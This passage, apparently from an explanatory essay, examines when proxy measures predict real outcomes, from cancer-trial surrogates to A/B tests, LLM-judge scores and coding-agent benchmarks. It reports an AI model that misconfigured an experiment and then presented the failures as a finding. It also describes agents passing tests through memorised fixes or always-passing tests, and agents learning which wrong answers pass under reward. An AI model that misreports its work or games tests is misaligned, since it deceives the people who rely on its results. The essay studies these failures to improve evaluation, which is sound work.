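A proxy's relationship with survival can change even when the drug, the patients and the biology stay the same. This is because overall survival is the time before the cancer progresses plus the time after, when patients usually start another treatment.

Suppose a drug delays progression by 4 months. After progression, patients live another 20 months if they get an effective second drug and 10 months if they don't. If half of each group gets the second drug, the first drug's survival benefit is also 4 months. But if 80% of the comparison group and only 30% of the treated group get it, average survival after progression is 18 months in the comparison group and 13 in the treated group. The treated patients then die a month sooner on average, even though the first drug still delays progression by 4 months.

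Felizzi and Paracha (2026), in *Post-Progression Treatment Regimes and the Limits of Cross-Trial Survival Transport*, simulated this effect in trials of 240,000 patients, 35% of whom had a particular biomarker. They kept the drug and the biology fixed and changed only the chance of getting an effective treatment after progression. Each pair of percentages in the table lists the treated group first.

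| Later treatment | Biomarker-negative patients who get it | Biomarker-positive patients who get it | Hazard ratio, progression or death | Hazard ratio for death, all patients | Hazard ratio for death, biomarker-positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 20% v 20% | 60% v 60% | 0.630 | 0.575 | 0.973 |
| Offsetting | 40% v 25% | 40% v 68% | 0.630 | 0.582 | 1.235 |
| More in comparison group | 10% v 50% | 30% v 80% | 0.630 | 0.841 | 1.518 |

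The progression results are identical, but in biomarker-positive patients the drug's apparent effect on survival goes from almost nothing to serious harm. The offsetting pattern is the hardest to notice because about 40% of each group gets later treatment overall, so a report that gave only those totals would make the comparison look fair.

The usual statistical corrections don't solve this. Felizzi and Paracha moved the results to a population in which 70% of patients had the biomarker. Over three years, the drug's true effect was to increase average survival by 1.49 months under the balanced pattern and 0.66 months under the offsetting one, but to reduce it by 1.26 months when the comparison group got more later treatment. Four methods that adjust for differences between patients failed when the pattern of later treatment changed, because that pattern depends on the health system rather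 than on patients' characteristics. Another common correction estimates survival as if nobody had received later treatment, a situation that doesn't exist in practice. When the researchers supplied the new population's actual treatment rates, the average error fell to 0.05 months or less.

This simulation was designed to produce the problem, so it can't show how often the problem occurs in real trials. The data needed to check are often missing. Felizzi and Paracha cite a review of 275 published cancer trials in which readers could assess later treatment in only 36%. In 55% of those assessable trials, later treatment fell below the standard of care. Studies that pool trials from different decades may therefore measure changes in medical practice as well as the quality of the proxy.

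The same can happen to a coding agent's test scores. If a company cuts back on human review, more of the faults that the tests miss will reach users at any given score. This is one way an approval threshold can become outdated while in use.

### Letting the relationship vary by class of drug

In advanced colorectal cancer, researchers found that progression-free survival predicted overall survival well across trials of modern chemotherapy. Other researchers found a weaker association when they included trials of newer drugs that target particular molecules. An analyst could study each class of drug separately, but a class may have only a handful of trials. Pooling the classes would provide more data but would assume that the relationship between the two measures is the same in every class.

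Papanikos, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships*, offer a compromise. Each class $j$ gets its own line:

$$\text{effect on survival} = \lambda_{0j} + \lambda_{1j} \times \text{effect on proxy} + \text{error}$$

For a good proxy, the slope $\lambda_{1j}$ is clearly different from zero, the intercept $\lambda_{0j}$ is zero and the error is small. The model assumes that the slopes of the different classes come from a common distribution:

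$$\lambda_{1j} \sim N(\beta_1, \xi_1^2)$$

Here $\beta_1$ is the average slope and $\xi_1$ is how much the slopes vary between classes. When a class has few trials, the model also uses data from the other classes to estimate its slope, which pulls the estimate towards the average. This helps if the classes are similar but is misleading if one is very different. A second version of the model therefore estimates the probability that each class's slope belongs with the rest. The lower that probability, the less the other classes affect the estimate for that class.

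The researchers tested both versions on simulated data from five classes with between 4 and 10 trials each. When the true slopes were similar, from 0.40 to 0.60, borrowing cut the average error in the estimated slope from 0.13 to 0.07. They then gave one class a slope of 0.60 and the others slopes of 1.55 to 1.70. In this case the error was 0.17 with full borrowing, 0.15 when each class was analysed separately, and 0.14 with the more cautious version.

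The cautious version was poor at detecting the unusual class when data were scarce. The model's estimated probability that this class belonged with the others was 31% with eight trials in the class, but 80% with only four. With four trials, its estimates therefore still relied heavily on data from classes that behaved differently.

A new class of treatment has no trials at first. The myeloma analyses behind the 2024 vote included no trials of CAR T-cell therapy, in which doctors re-engineer a patient's own immune cells to attack the cancer, and the FDA says it doesn't know whether the results apply to this therapy. With full borrowing, the model could still make a prediction by assuming that CAR T-cell therapy resembles the older drugs. Checking that assumption would take trials of CAR T-cell therapy that measure both MRD and survival.

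## Offline scores in place of live tests of AI products

Cancer researchers often have only a handful of trials for each class of drug, but large online companies have thousands of A/B tests, in which they randomly give some users the current version of a product and others a changed one. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 such tests a year, each typically lasting three days to three months.

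The companies usually want to know what users will do over the following quarters or years, so they use short-term behaviour as a proxy. Companies with AI products often add an earlier proxy, an automated score that they calculate before any user sees the change.

### Combining several short-term measures

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term measures into one prediction of a long-term outcome. They use two sets of data. One is an experiment in which researchers know who received the treatment and what happened soon afterwards, but not the long-term outcome. The other is a set of ordinary records that contain both the short-term measures and the long-term outcome. The records show how to predict the outcome, and the researchers apply that prediction to everyone in the experiment. If the prediction is linear:

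$$\text{estimated long-term effect} = \sum_k \gamma_k \times (\text{effect on short-term measure } k)$$

Here $\gamma_k$ is the weight that the records give to measure $k$.

Basing a prediction on several measures makes it harder for a treatment to raise the prediction without improving the outcome. Suppose a company learns from informative advertisements that clicks are often followed by purchases. It would overrate a clickbait advertisement that attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. If the prediction also included time spent on the website, the company would see that these visitors left quickly.

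The method needs random assignment or an adequate adjustment for differences between the groups. It also needs Prentice's last condition to hold for all the measures taken together. Finally, it needs comparability, which means that people with the same background and short-term results must have the same long-term prospects in both datasets. Athey and colleagues point out that earlier work on surrogates relied on comparability without stating it.

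They tested the method on GAIN, a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California in the 1980s. The experiment covered 5,445 people in Riverside, and the records covered 13,725 people in three other places. Over nine years, the programme raised average employment in Riverside by 6.4 percentage points. The table compares two ways of estimating that figure early.

| Quarters of data used | Surrogate index | Average effect so far |
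|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 10.8 |
| 24 | 6.4 | 8.5 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so for years the average effect to date was an overestimate. The index was nearly right after 18 months.

Because Athey and colleagues had the full nine years of data, they could also test their assumptions. With six quarters of data, Prentice's condition passed but comparability failed. The later employment rate in Riverside was about 1.1 percentage points lower than that of people elsewhere with the same background and short-term results. In an earlier draft, *The Surrogate Index* (2019), they had suggested that researchers could typically achieve comparability by choosing well-matched data.

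The estimate may have survived because subtracting the control group from the treated group cancels out a gap that is the same for everyone, though it would not cancel out one that varied with the short-term results. Without the comparability assumption, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 19.4.

### How short tests have fared online

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, tried the method on 200 past A/B tests of 1,098 changes to Netflix's personalisation algorithms. They used the first 14 days of each test to predict the result after 63 days. The predicted and measured results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Of the changes that looked worth launching based on the predictions, 79% still did based on the measured results, and none proved significantly harmful.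 Of the changes that looked worth launching based on the measured results, 65% had also looked worth launching based on the predictions.

The results here were fairly easy to predict. Most of the changes had no significant effect after 63 days, so always predicting "no effect" would also have been right most of the time. And the outcome was a daily average over all 63 days, including the 14 used to predict it. Still, missing a third of the good changes may be acceptable. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to make up for the loss, and it could run up to four times as many.

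The workshop participants mostly agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions. The exceptions often involve the quality of content. For a random group of users, Facebook once weakened the parts of its ranking system that held back clickbait and similar material. After a month those users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active.

Participants also generally agreed that a surrogate index works well only within one class of experiment. An index learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading for changes to ranking. An index can also fail within its class once teams try to raise it. Suppose past changes to notifications that raised activity on day 7 also raised it on day 60. A team could then raise the day-7 figure by sending a notification every seven days, and that figure would no longer predict activity on day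 60. At least one participant thought that broader measures could work across classes. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that Netflix tested a new proxy on 123 past experiments, choosing ones that resembled those it planned to judge.

### Scoring a change before users see it

A company can also score an AI product offline by running the new version on test tasks and having an LLM judge grade the results. Some researchers use language models to simulate the users too. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) warns that a test with simulated users is valid only if assumptions like surrogacy and comparability hold, and that these assumptions are hardest to justify where simulation would help most.

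*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compares offline scores with live results at Nubank, a financial company. Its main example is an agent that helps customers find out where their new bank card is. LLM judges checked the agent's conversations for several kinds of failure. On four of these checks, the judges matched the majority verdict of three human analysts 73% to 89% of the time.

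Nubank then tried ten variants of the agent on real customers. It measured satisfaction with a net promoter score, which is based on how likely customers say they are to recommend the service. The two variants with the largest offline improvements, about 20 to 25 points fewer failures, also had the largest gains in satisfaction, up to 37 points. Another variant barely improved on either measure.

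This is encouraging, but later variants built on earlier ones, so the ten were not independent changes. Nubank also used the offline scores to discard unpromising variants, so nobody knows how customers would have rated those.

The relationship between failure rates and satisfaction varied among Nubank's other agents. For an agent that handles overdue debts, failures fell by 3.5 points and satisfaction rose by 40. For one that answers questions about credit limits, two failure rates fell by about 15 and 11 points, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5. The products had different judges and starting points, so a company that used one product's ratio to predict satisfaction gains in another could be badly wrong.

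### Why agreement with human graders is not enough

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), written at Spotify, works out when a company can safely release a change based on its offline score, without an A/B test. It separates four claims people might make when they call a score valid.

| Level | What people compare | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Single outputs | The judge and human graders give the same verdicts |
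| Cross-system | Whole models | A benchmark ranks models as people do |
| Unit | Users within one test | The change affects each user's outcome only through the score |
| Trial | Changes to the product | Changes that raised the score more also helped users more |

Companies usually check the first two, but the decision to release a change depends on the last. Suppose a support agent starts adding a full explanation of company policy to every reply. The judge and the human graders agree, correctly, that the replies are more complete. But customers give up halfway through and phone instead, so the change has made the service worse.

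A correlation between a proxy and an outcome across individual users doesn't guarantee that a change that improves the proxy will improve the outcome either, as the heart drugs showed for patients. In *Evaluating Surrogates in Individual Treatment Regimes*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) construct a case in which the correlation is close to 1 because a background factor raises both the proxy and the outcome, yet the treatment raises the proxy and lowers the outcome.

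Schultzberg proves that a score can have perfect unit-level validity and no trial-level validity. In one construction, every change affects users only through the score, but a higher score helps users in some tests and harms them in others. A team then can't tell from a large gain in the score whether the next change will help. With offline scores, a company normally can't check unit-level validity, because the score is measured on replies to test tasks and the outcome is measured on customers.

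### A rule for releasing without a live test

Schultzberg's main example is a support agent. The offline score is the share of replies that a judge considers correct under company policy. The true outcome is the share of customers whose problem is solved without a transfer to a human and who don't contact support again within seven days.

The company has records of 200 past changes, each with an offline result and an A/B test. The true effects on the score average 0.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2. The true effects on the outcome average 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The trial-level R-squared between these true effects is 0.6. Random measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 point for the score effects and 0.3 for the outcome effects.

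That error makes the score look much worse than it is. True effects account for only 4/(4 + 1) = 80% of the variance in the measured score effects and 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 50% of the variance in the measured outcome effects. The company would therefore see an R-squared of about 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. If it knows how large the errors are, it can subtract their variances and recover an R-squared close to 0.6.

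Now suppose a new change raises the measured score by $x$ points. The best prediction of its effect on the outcome is:

$$0.05 + \frac{0.465}{4 + 1}\,(x - 0.5)$$

The 0.465 is the covariance of the true effects, $\sqrt{0.6} \times 2 \times 0.3$. The actual effect varies around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.216. At $x = 2.94$ the prediction is 0.277, or 1.28 standard deviations above zero, so there is a 10% chance that the change does not help. A company that accepts a 10% risk can release any change that gains at least 2.94 points. It can likewise drop any change that loses at least 3.02 points, and it should run an A/B test on any change in between. The 2.94-point threshold is a form of the surrogate threshold effect used in medicine.

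The next table shows how much testing this would save at different strengths of relationship, with the same 10% limit.

| True R-squared | Release at or above | Released | Dropped | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Even with a very good score, the company would test more than half of its changes. Halving the random error in the score also helps. With an R-squared of 0.6, it lowers the release threshold from 2.94 to 2.36 points.

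These figures assume the company knows the true averages and variances, but in practice it has to estimate them. Schultzberg simulated companies with 200 past changes and a 5% limit. On average, 3.0% of the changes they released failed to help, but 13% of the companies exceeded the limit.

### A judge that is less accurate on the new system

Random error shrinks as the company grades more replies, but a judge can also make systematic errors. If the judge is equally accurate on both versions of the agent, its errors shrink every measured difference between them by the same proportion, which does little harm. It does more harm if it is slightly worse at recognising good replies from the new version.

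| | Current agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that are correct | 63% | 65% |
| Correct replies that the judge passes | 90% | 87% |
| Wrong replies that the judge passes | 5% | 5% |
| All replies that the judge passes | 58.55% | 58.30% |

The new agent is 2 points better, but its score is 0.25 points lower. Grading more replies would only make the company more confident that the new agent is worse.

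This might happen because the new agent writes in an unfamiliar style. Language models also tend to favour their own writing, so a judge may overrate an agent built on the same model. Replacing the agent's model is therefore more likely to cause the problem than rewording its prompt.

The company can measure the bias by having people grade replies from both versions. Without those grades, if it knew only that the judge's accuracy might differ by up to 3 points between versions, it could only place the true change between −3.8 and +3.2. Comparing several judges can't replace human grades. After Nubank improved its judging instructions, several OpenAI models agreed closely on one of its checks, but they could all still be underrating the same kind of reply.

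### Mixing different kinds of change

Adding drug G to the invented trials hid a relationship that held among the other drugs. Pooling can also make a relationship appear where none exists.

Suppose a company makes two kinds of change equally often. One kind lowers both the score and the outcome by 3 on average, and the other raises both by 3. Within each kind, the two effects are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, so R-squared is zero. When the company pools the two kinds, the gap between their averages adds 9 to each variance and creates a covariance of 9. The pooled R-squared is 9²/(10 × 10) = 0.81, even though the score only helps the company tell which kind of change it made, which it already knew.

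In a more realistic simulation, Schultzberg pooled one class of changes with an R-squared of 0.72 and another with 0.02, and the pooled R-squared was 0.27. With a 5% limit, the pooled rule released 9.8% of the changes in the weaker class, and 10.6% of those did not help. A rule fitted to that class alone would have sent every change to an A/B test. Nubank's ten variants also mixed several kinds of change, including new tools, revised instructions and a different underlying model, which is another reason for caution about their correlation.

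### A trial on real headlines

Schultzberg also applied the method to public data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. After exclusions, 183 pairs of headlines remained, each from a separate test. An LLM judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

The corrected R-squared was 0.023. Random error would have reduced a real relationship by only about a third, so it does not explain the low value. The fitted release threshold was a gain of 134 points on a 0-to-100 scale, so under the rule, all 183 changes went to an A/B test.

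The judge rated clarity while the website measured clicks, and a headline can attract clicks by holding back the point of the story. So the result shows that the rule can reject an unsuitable score, not that offline scores are useless. The 183 pairs covered ten kinds of headline change, with too few of each to study separately. The paper includes no real case in which the rule approved a change and users then benefited.

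### Where the rule is fragile

The rule's strongest assumption is that past changes and the next one come from the same population. It also assumes that errors in the score are unrelated to errors in the outcome, that the company knows the size of both, and that the true effects follow a normal distribution. The last assumption implies a straight-line relationship with the same scatter everywhere, which would not hold if, for example, replies became so good that customers no longer noticed further improvements.

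Schultzberg simulated several violations, using 200 past changes and a 10% limit.

| Violation | Estimated R-squared (true value) | Released | Released changes that did not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 (0.60) | 14.7% | 5.2% |
| Company understates its random error by 20% | 0.34 (0.60) | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Errors in score and outcome have a correlation of 0.3 | 0.86 (0.60) | 26.0% | 9.6% |
| Errors in score and outcome have a correlation of 0.5 | 0.98 (0.60) | 31.1% | 11.6% |
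| One change in five belongs to a hidden class with a weak link | 0.34 (0.33) | 3.9% | 26.2% |

Understating the error only makes the company too cautious. Correlated errors in the proxy and the outcome are more dangerous, and they arise easily if the judge scores the same live conversations that supply the outcome, because a group that happens to have easier questions will do better on both. Sigerson and colleagues describe how to see this effect by randomly reshuffling which users count as having received each change. Reshuffling removes any real effects, yet strong relationships between the measures still appear. One remedy is to split the users in each test, measuring the proxy in one half and the outcome in the other.

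The hidden class is the most worrying case because about a quarter of the released changes don't help, even though the estimated R-squared is almost exactly right. All the simulations in the table satisfy the assumption that the next change resembles the past ones.

Many companies also have biased records because, like Nubank, they ran A/B tests only on changes that had already scored well offline. These records cover a narrower range of scores, so subtracting the usual amount of random error can remove too much variation. In one of Schultzberg's examples, this makes a true R-squared of 0.6 appear as a perfect 1. A company can correct for this only if it knows how it chose which changes to test.

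Developers can also weaken the rule by revising a change until its score just clears the threshold. More of the released changes then score near the threshold, where the risk is highest, and some will have cleared it only because measurement error raised their scores.

### Keeping track of the outcome

Once the company adopts the rule, it stops learning whether the rule works. It runs A/B tests only on changes that score between −3.02 and 2.94, so it never measures the effect of those it releases without testing them. Schultzberg proves that the remaining data are compatible with any failure rate among these untested releases, even 100%. Medicine could face a similar problem with bone density, because companies that win approval on density alone won't need trials large enough to show whether it still predicts fractures.

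The remedy is an audit experiment, in which the company runs A/B tests on a random share of the changes it would otherwise release directly. In the support-agent example, these changes should improve the outcome by 0.38 points on average. If the audited changes do clearly worse than that, the company should go back to testing everything.

Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 changes in each period. From the seventh period, its developers start finding changes that raise the score without helping customers. Beyond a true gain of 2 points, each point on the score lowers the expected effect on the outcome by 0.08. Without audits, the company releases about 19 changes per period, and 31% of them do not help. Monitoring the ordinary A/B tests reveals the problem in only 1.7% of simulated runs. Auditing 40% of releases detects the problem in 96% of runs, typically three and a half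 periods after it begins, and reduces the number of harmful releases made after it begins from 59 to 23 per run.

A company can audit a release without delaying it by giving the new version to most customers while a small group keeps the old one. Schultzberg leaves open how many releases to audit. A company that releases few changes directly would save few A/B tests by using the score, and would have to audit a large share of those releases to learn anything.

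## Software tests as judges of code written by agents

Programmers have long scored code automatically by writing tests, small programs that run a piece of software and check that it behaves as expected. AI developers now grade agents' changes with tests that people wrote for human changes, but without the human review that used to accompany those tests.

### How one check became the only check

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project by opening a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads the change, often asks for revisions, and decides whether to merge it into the project's code. The contributor usually adds tests to show that the change works. These tests can be narrow because the maintainer also reads the code and may notice what they miss.

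OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, tests agents on issues that people reported and fixed in 12 Python projects. For each issue, the agent gets the description and the code as it was before the fix, and writes its own change, or patch. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the agent can't see. The first set contains tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it. The second contains tests that passed both times, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The patch has to pass every test in both sets.

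In 2024 OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of these problems for vague descriptions and for tests that would fail a good patch. It kept 500 that seemed fair, and this set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of coding ability for new models. The engineers did not check whether a maintainer would accept the patches that passed the tests.

### What maintainers thought of the patches

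METR, which evaluates AI models, has found that models with high scores on such benchmarks often write patches that maintainers would not accept (noted in *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). In a METR study published in March 2026, four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the problems. Of these, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed.

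The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, without being told which patches were human. They accepted only 68% of the human patches. Most of those they rejected probably had minor faults, because the maintainers rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to mergeable on average. Still, a maintainer's verdict is a noisy measurement, so it would be unfair to expect agents to reach 100%.

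METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of problems and maintainers would merge its patches on 24%. The raw gap is 36 points. The adjustment raises the acceptance rate to 24%/0.68, or 35%, and narrows the gap to 25 points. METR's actual average gap was 35 points before the adjustment and 24 after it, with a standard error of 2.7. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

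That standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. The 68% comes from only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap in the invented example between 16 and 30 points. The gap is real, but its size is less certain than METR's figure suggests.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code, and some didn't fix the reported problem at all, even though they had passed the tests.

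The reasons also varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to do what they were supposed to. Maintainers accepted barely more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of Opus 4's rejected patches passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models. So a pass was weaker evidence of good code if GPT-5 had written the patch, which violates Prentice's last condition.

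It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. The rate of acceptance by maintainers rose more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). The difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release. In scikit-learn, the trend went the other way.

METR does not conclude that agents can't write mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after review, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The review also differed from a normal one in ways that could have favoured either side. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the old human patches, but METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The newest model in the study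 was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, so the 24-point gap may not hold for current models.

### Tests that reject correct work

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models, so it audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

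The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a particular implementation. In one problem, the agent has to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are labels in the code that state a variable's data type. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution fails if its function has any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, one human contributor had fixed three issues in a single pull request. The description given to the agent covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

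The flawed problems make up about 16% of the full benchmark, so an agent that could not guess or remember the missing details would struggle to score much above 84%. The best models were already close to that score.

METR's data seem to contradict this. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found an acceptable patch for only one problem. With so small a sample, the true share of such problems could be almost one in five. The studies also differed in that OpenAI's reviewers asked whether a correct patch could fail, while METR's maintainers judged patches that agents had written, many of which may have deserved to fail for other reasons.

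OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated pipeline with a final human check found 200 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks (27%) to be broken, while a separate group of engineers counted 249 (34%). The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, so at least 8% of all tasks must be both broken and passed, or at least 14% by the engineers' count. Some broken tasks have tests so incomplete that a partial fix passes. In others, a model may have guessed or remembered a detail that it had no fair way of knowing.

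OpenAI says these tests are strict because a contributor writes a test to confirm one particular change and has no reason to allow for other ways of making it.

Better tests can largely fix this fault, because people can look for it before testing any agent. For each task in FrontierCode, a coding benchmark from the AI company Cognition, the author has to write a valid solution that differs from the standard one. If that solution fails, the grading is too rigid. FrontierCode also uses a language model to adapt some tests to the names and wording that an agent chose, but the model might also remove the part of a test that would have caught a real bug.

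### What tests leave out

FrontierCode is an attempt to grade code on what maintainers care about. More than 20 open-source developers built its first 150 tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Ordinary tests check whether the patch works. Other automated checks limit which files the agent may touch and how much code it may add, and a language model reviews the patch against written criteria for qualities such as readability. The maintainer marks some criteria as blockers, which a patch must meet to be merged. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch is scored by the weighted share of criteria it meets.

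One task shows why running the code isn't always enough to judge it. The agent has to create a helper for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The screen shows the same text as if every line had gone through the helper. But the maintainer made this a blocker, because if someone later changes where the helper sends its warnings, the first line will go to the new place and the rest to the old one.

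Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. It puts more weight on thoroughness, meaning the things a competent programmer would do without being asked. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent should fix both.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
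|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. None of these figures is the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so the share of patches that clear every blocker is at least as high as the score and may be much higher.

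Claude Opus 5.5 led SWE-2 by less than 5 points on the older version and by almost 22 on the newer one. Although the same company made both versions using much the same method, a developer who assumed the first gap would hold on harder work would have badly underestimated Opus's lead. The tasks and the grading both changed, so it's impossible to tell from these scores how much each change affected the gap.

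FrontierCode may well be a better proxy than SWE-bench Verified, but the evidence is thin. Lu and colleagues report that its false positive rate, which measures how often it passes bad patches, is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. That doesn't establish that maintainers reviewing the patches blind, as in METR's study, would agree with its scores. Cognition sells its own coding agent, Devin, and keeps the benchmark's tasks private so that they don't end up in training data, which also makes them harder for outsiders to check. Epoch AI, a research group that rates benchmarks, concludes in *FrontierCode 1.1* that there is not enough information to rate it.

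Even code that a project has merged is an imperfect standard. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because the reviewers found subtle faults in the original. In one case, an agent found a security hole in the merged code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers.

Better grading can solve part of this problem. A maintainer can turn "fix every instance of the bug" into a test, and a limit on changed files is easy to enforce. But whether code will be easy to maintain is a matter of judgement, and a benchmark that uses a language model to judge this has the problems of LLM judges, including the risk that the judge is less accurate on a new agent's style.

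### Similar scores, different work

Epoch AI has compared models' results on many benchmarks, combined into one index, with their performance on tasks its own staff do, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic. It grades the models' work against the standard it sets for employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens (the units of text they process), so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A report like that can meet most of the criteria and still be worthless, which is why FrontierCode scores a patch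 at zero if it fails a blocker.

The index had also put the two models close together. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, although Fable 5.1 led on software by 167 to 164.

A month later, Epoch tested the two models' successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). They were again nearly equal on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's work and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Neither met the standard for employees. Models that nearly tied on the index had therefore also tied on the work in October, but were far apart in November. In the terms used for offline scores, the index lacked cross-system validity for this pair of models and this kind of work. The work comes from a single organisation,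 though, and another employer might have found a smaller gap or none.

### Passing without doing the task

An agent can also pass a test in a way the test's author never intended, most simply by looking up the answer. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch cuts off network access when it runs the benchmark and deletes the project's later history, because that history contains the human fix.

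A model may also have seen the answer in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. While working on the task, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the benchmark's human fixes or problem descriptions. A remembered patch may be good code, but passing the tests with it doesn't show that the model can fix an employer's next bug, which won't have a published fix.

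Incomplete tests are a different problem because they can let a bad patch pass. Engineers who reviewed flagged tasks in SWE-bench Pro chose incomplete tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark. The automated pipeline's figure was only 4.1%, so automated audits may miss many of these gaps.

Cognition looks in advance for ways that a wrong or unfinished solution could get a passing score. Each task's author tries to find them by playing a lazy or dishonest programmer, and the company asks Devin to look for more. FrontierCode also takes the tests that an agent writes and runs them on the original, faulty code, where they are supposed to fail. This stops an agent from submitting tests that always pass.

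On its own, that check would let through many poor tests. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, asked three small open models to write tests for known bugs. Of the 722 submissions that ran and failed on the faulty code, only 208 (28.8%) also passed once the real fix was in place, gave the same result when repeated, and kept failing after an unrelated change. Most of the others failed for reasons unrelated to the bug. Larger models would probably do better, and FrontierCode has other criteria that might catch such tests.

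The damage from a gap in the tests depends on how hard the task is and how many attempts the agent gets. Suppose 5 in 100 attempts are wrong but pass the tests, and the agent keeps trying until one passes. On an easy task, where 60 in 100 attempts are correct, about 8% of the accepted patches are wrong. On a hard task, where only 1 in 100 is correct, 83% are wrong. If better tests cut the wrong attempts that pass from 5 in 100 to 1 in 100, half of the accepted patches on the hard task are still wrong.

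Better tests therefore reduce this fault but don't eliminate it, and they help least on difficult work, which is where people most want to use agents. The problem is worse if a developer uses the tests as a reward in training, because the agent can learn which wrong answers pass. Developers also can't find the gaps in a fixed set of tests from its results alone, since every wrong patch that passes counts as a success.

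Someone outside the scoring process has to review patches that passed. A developer could send a random sample of them to maintainers who don't know which agent wrote them, and repeat this audit for each new model. METR's review was close to this, but the newest model it covered was about six months old by the time the review appeared.

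## Rewards carried between mathematics and open-ended conversation

Developers can check a program by running it and a math answer by comparing it with the known solution. Advice, conversation and stories have no such check, so developers score them with reward models. Researchers have begun to test what happens when they use a score made for one kind of task to train a model for the other.

### Two ways to score an answer

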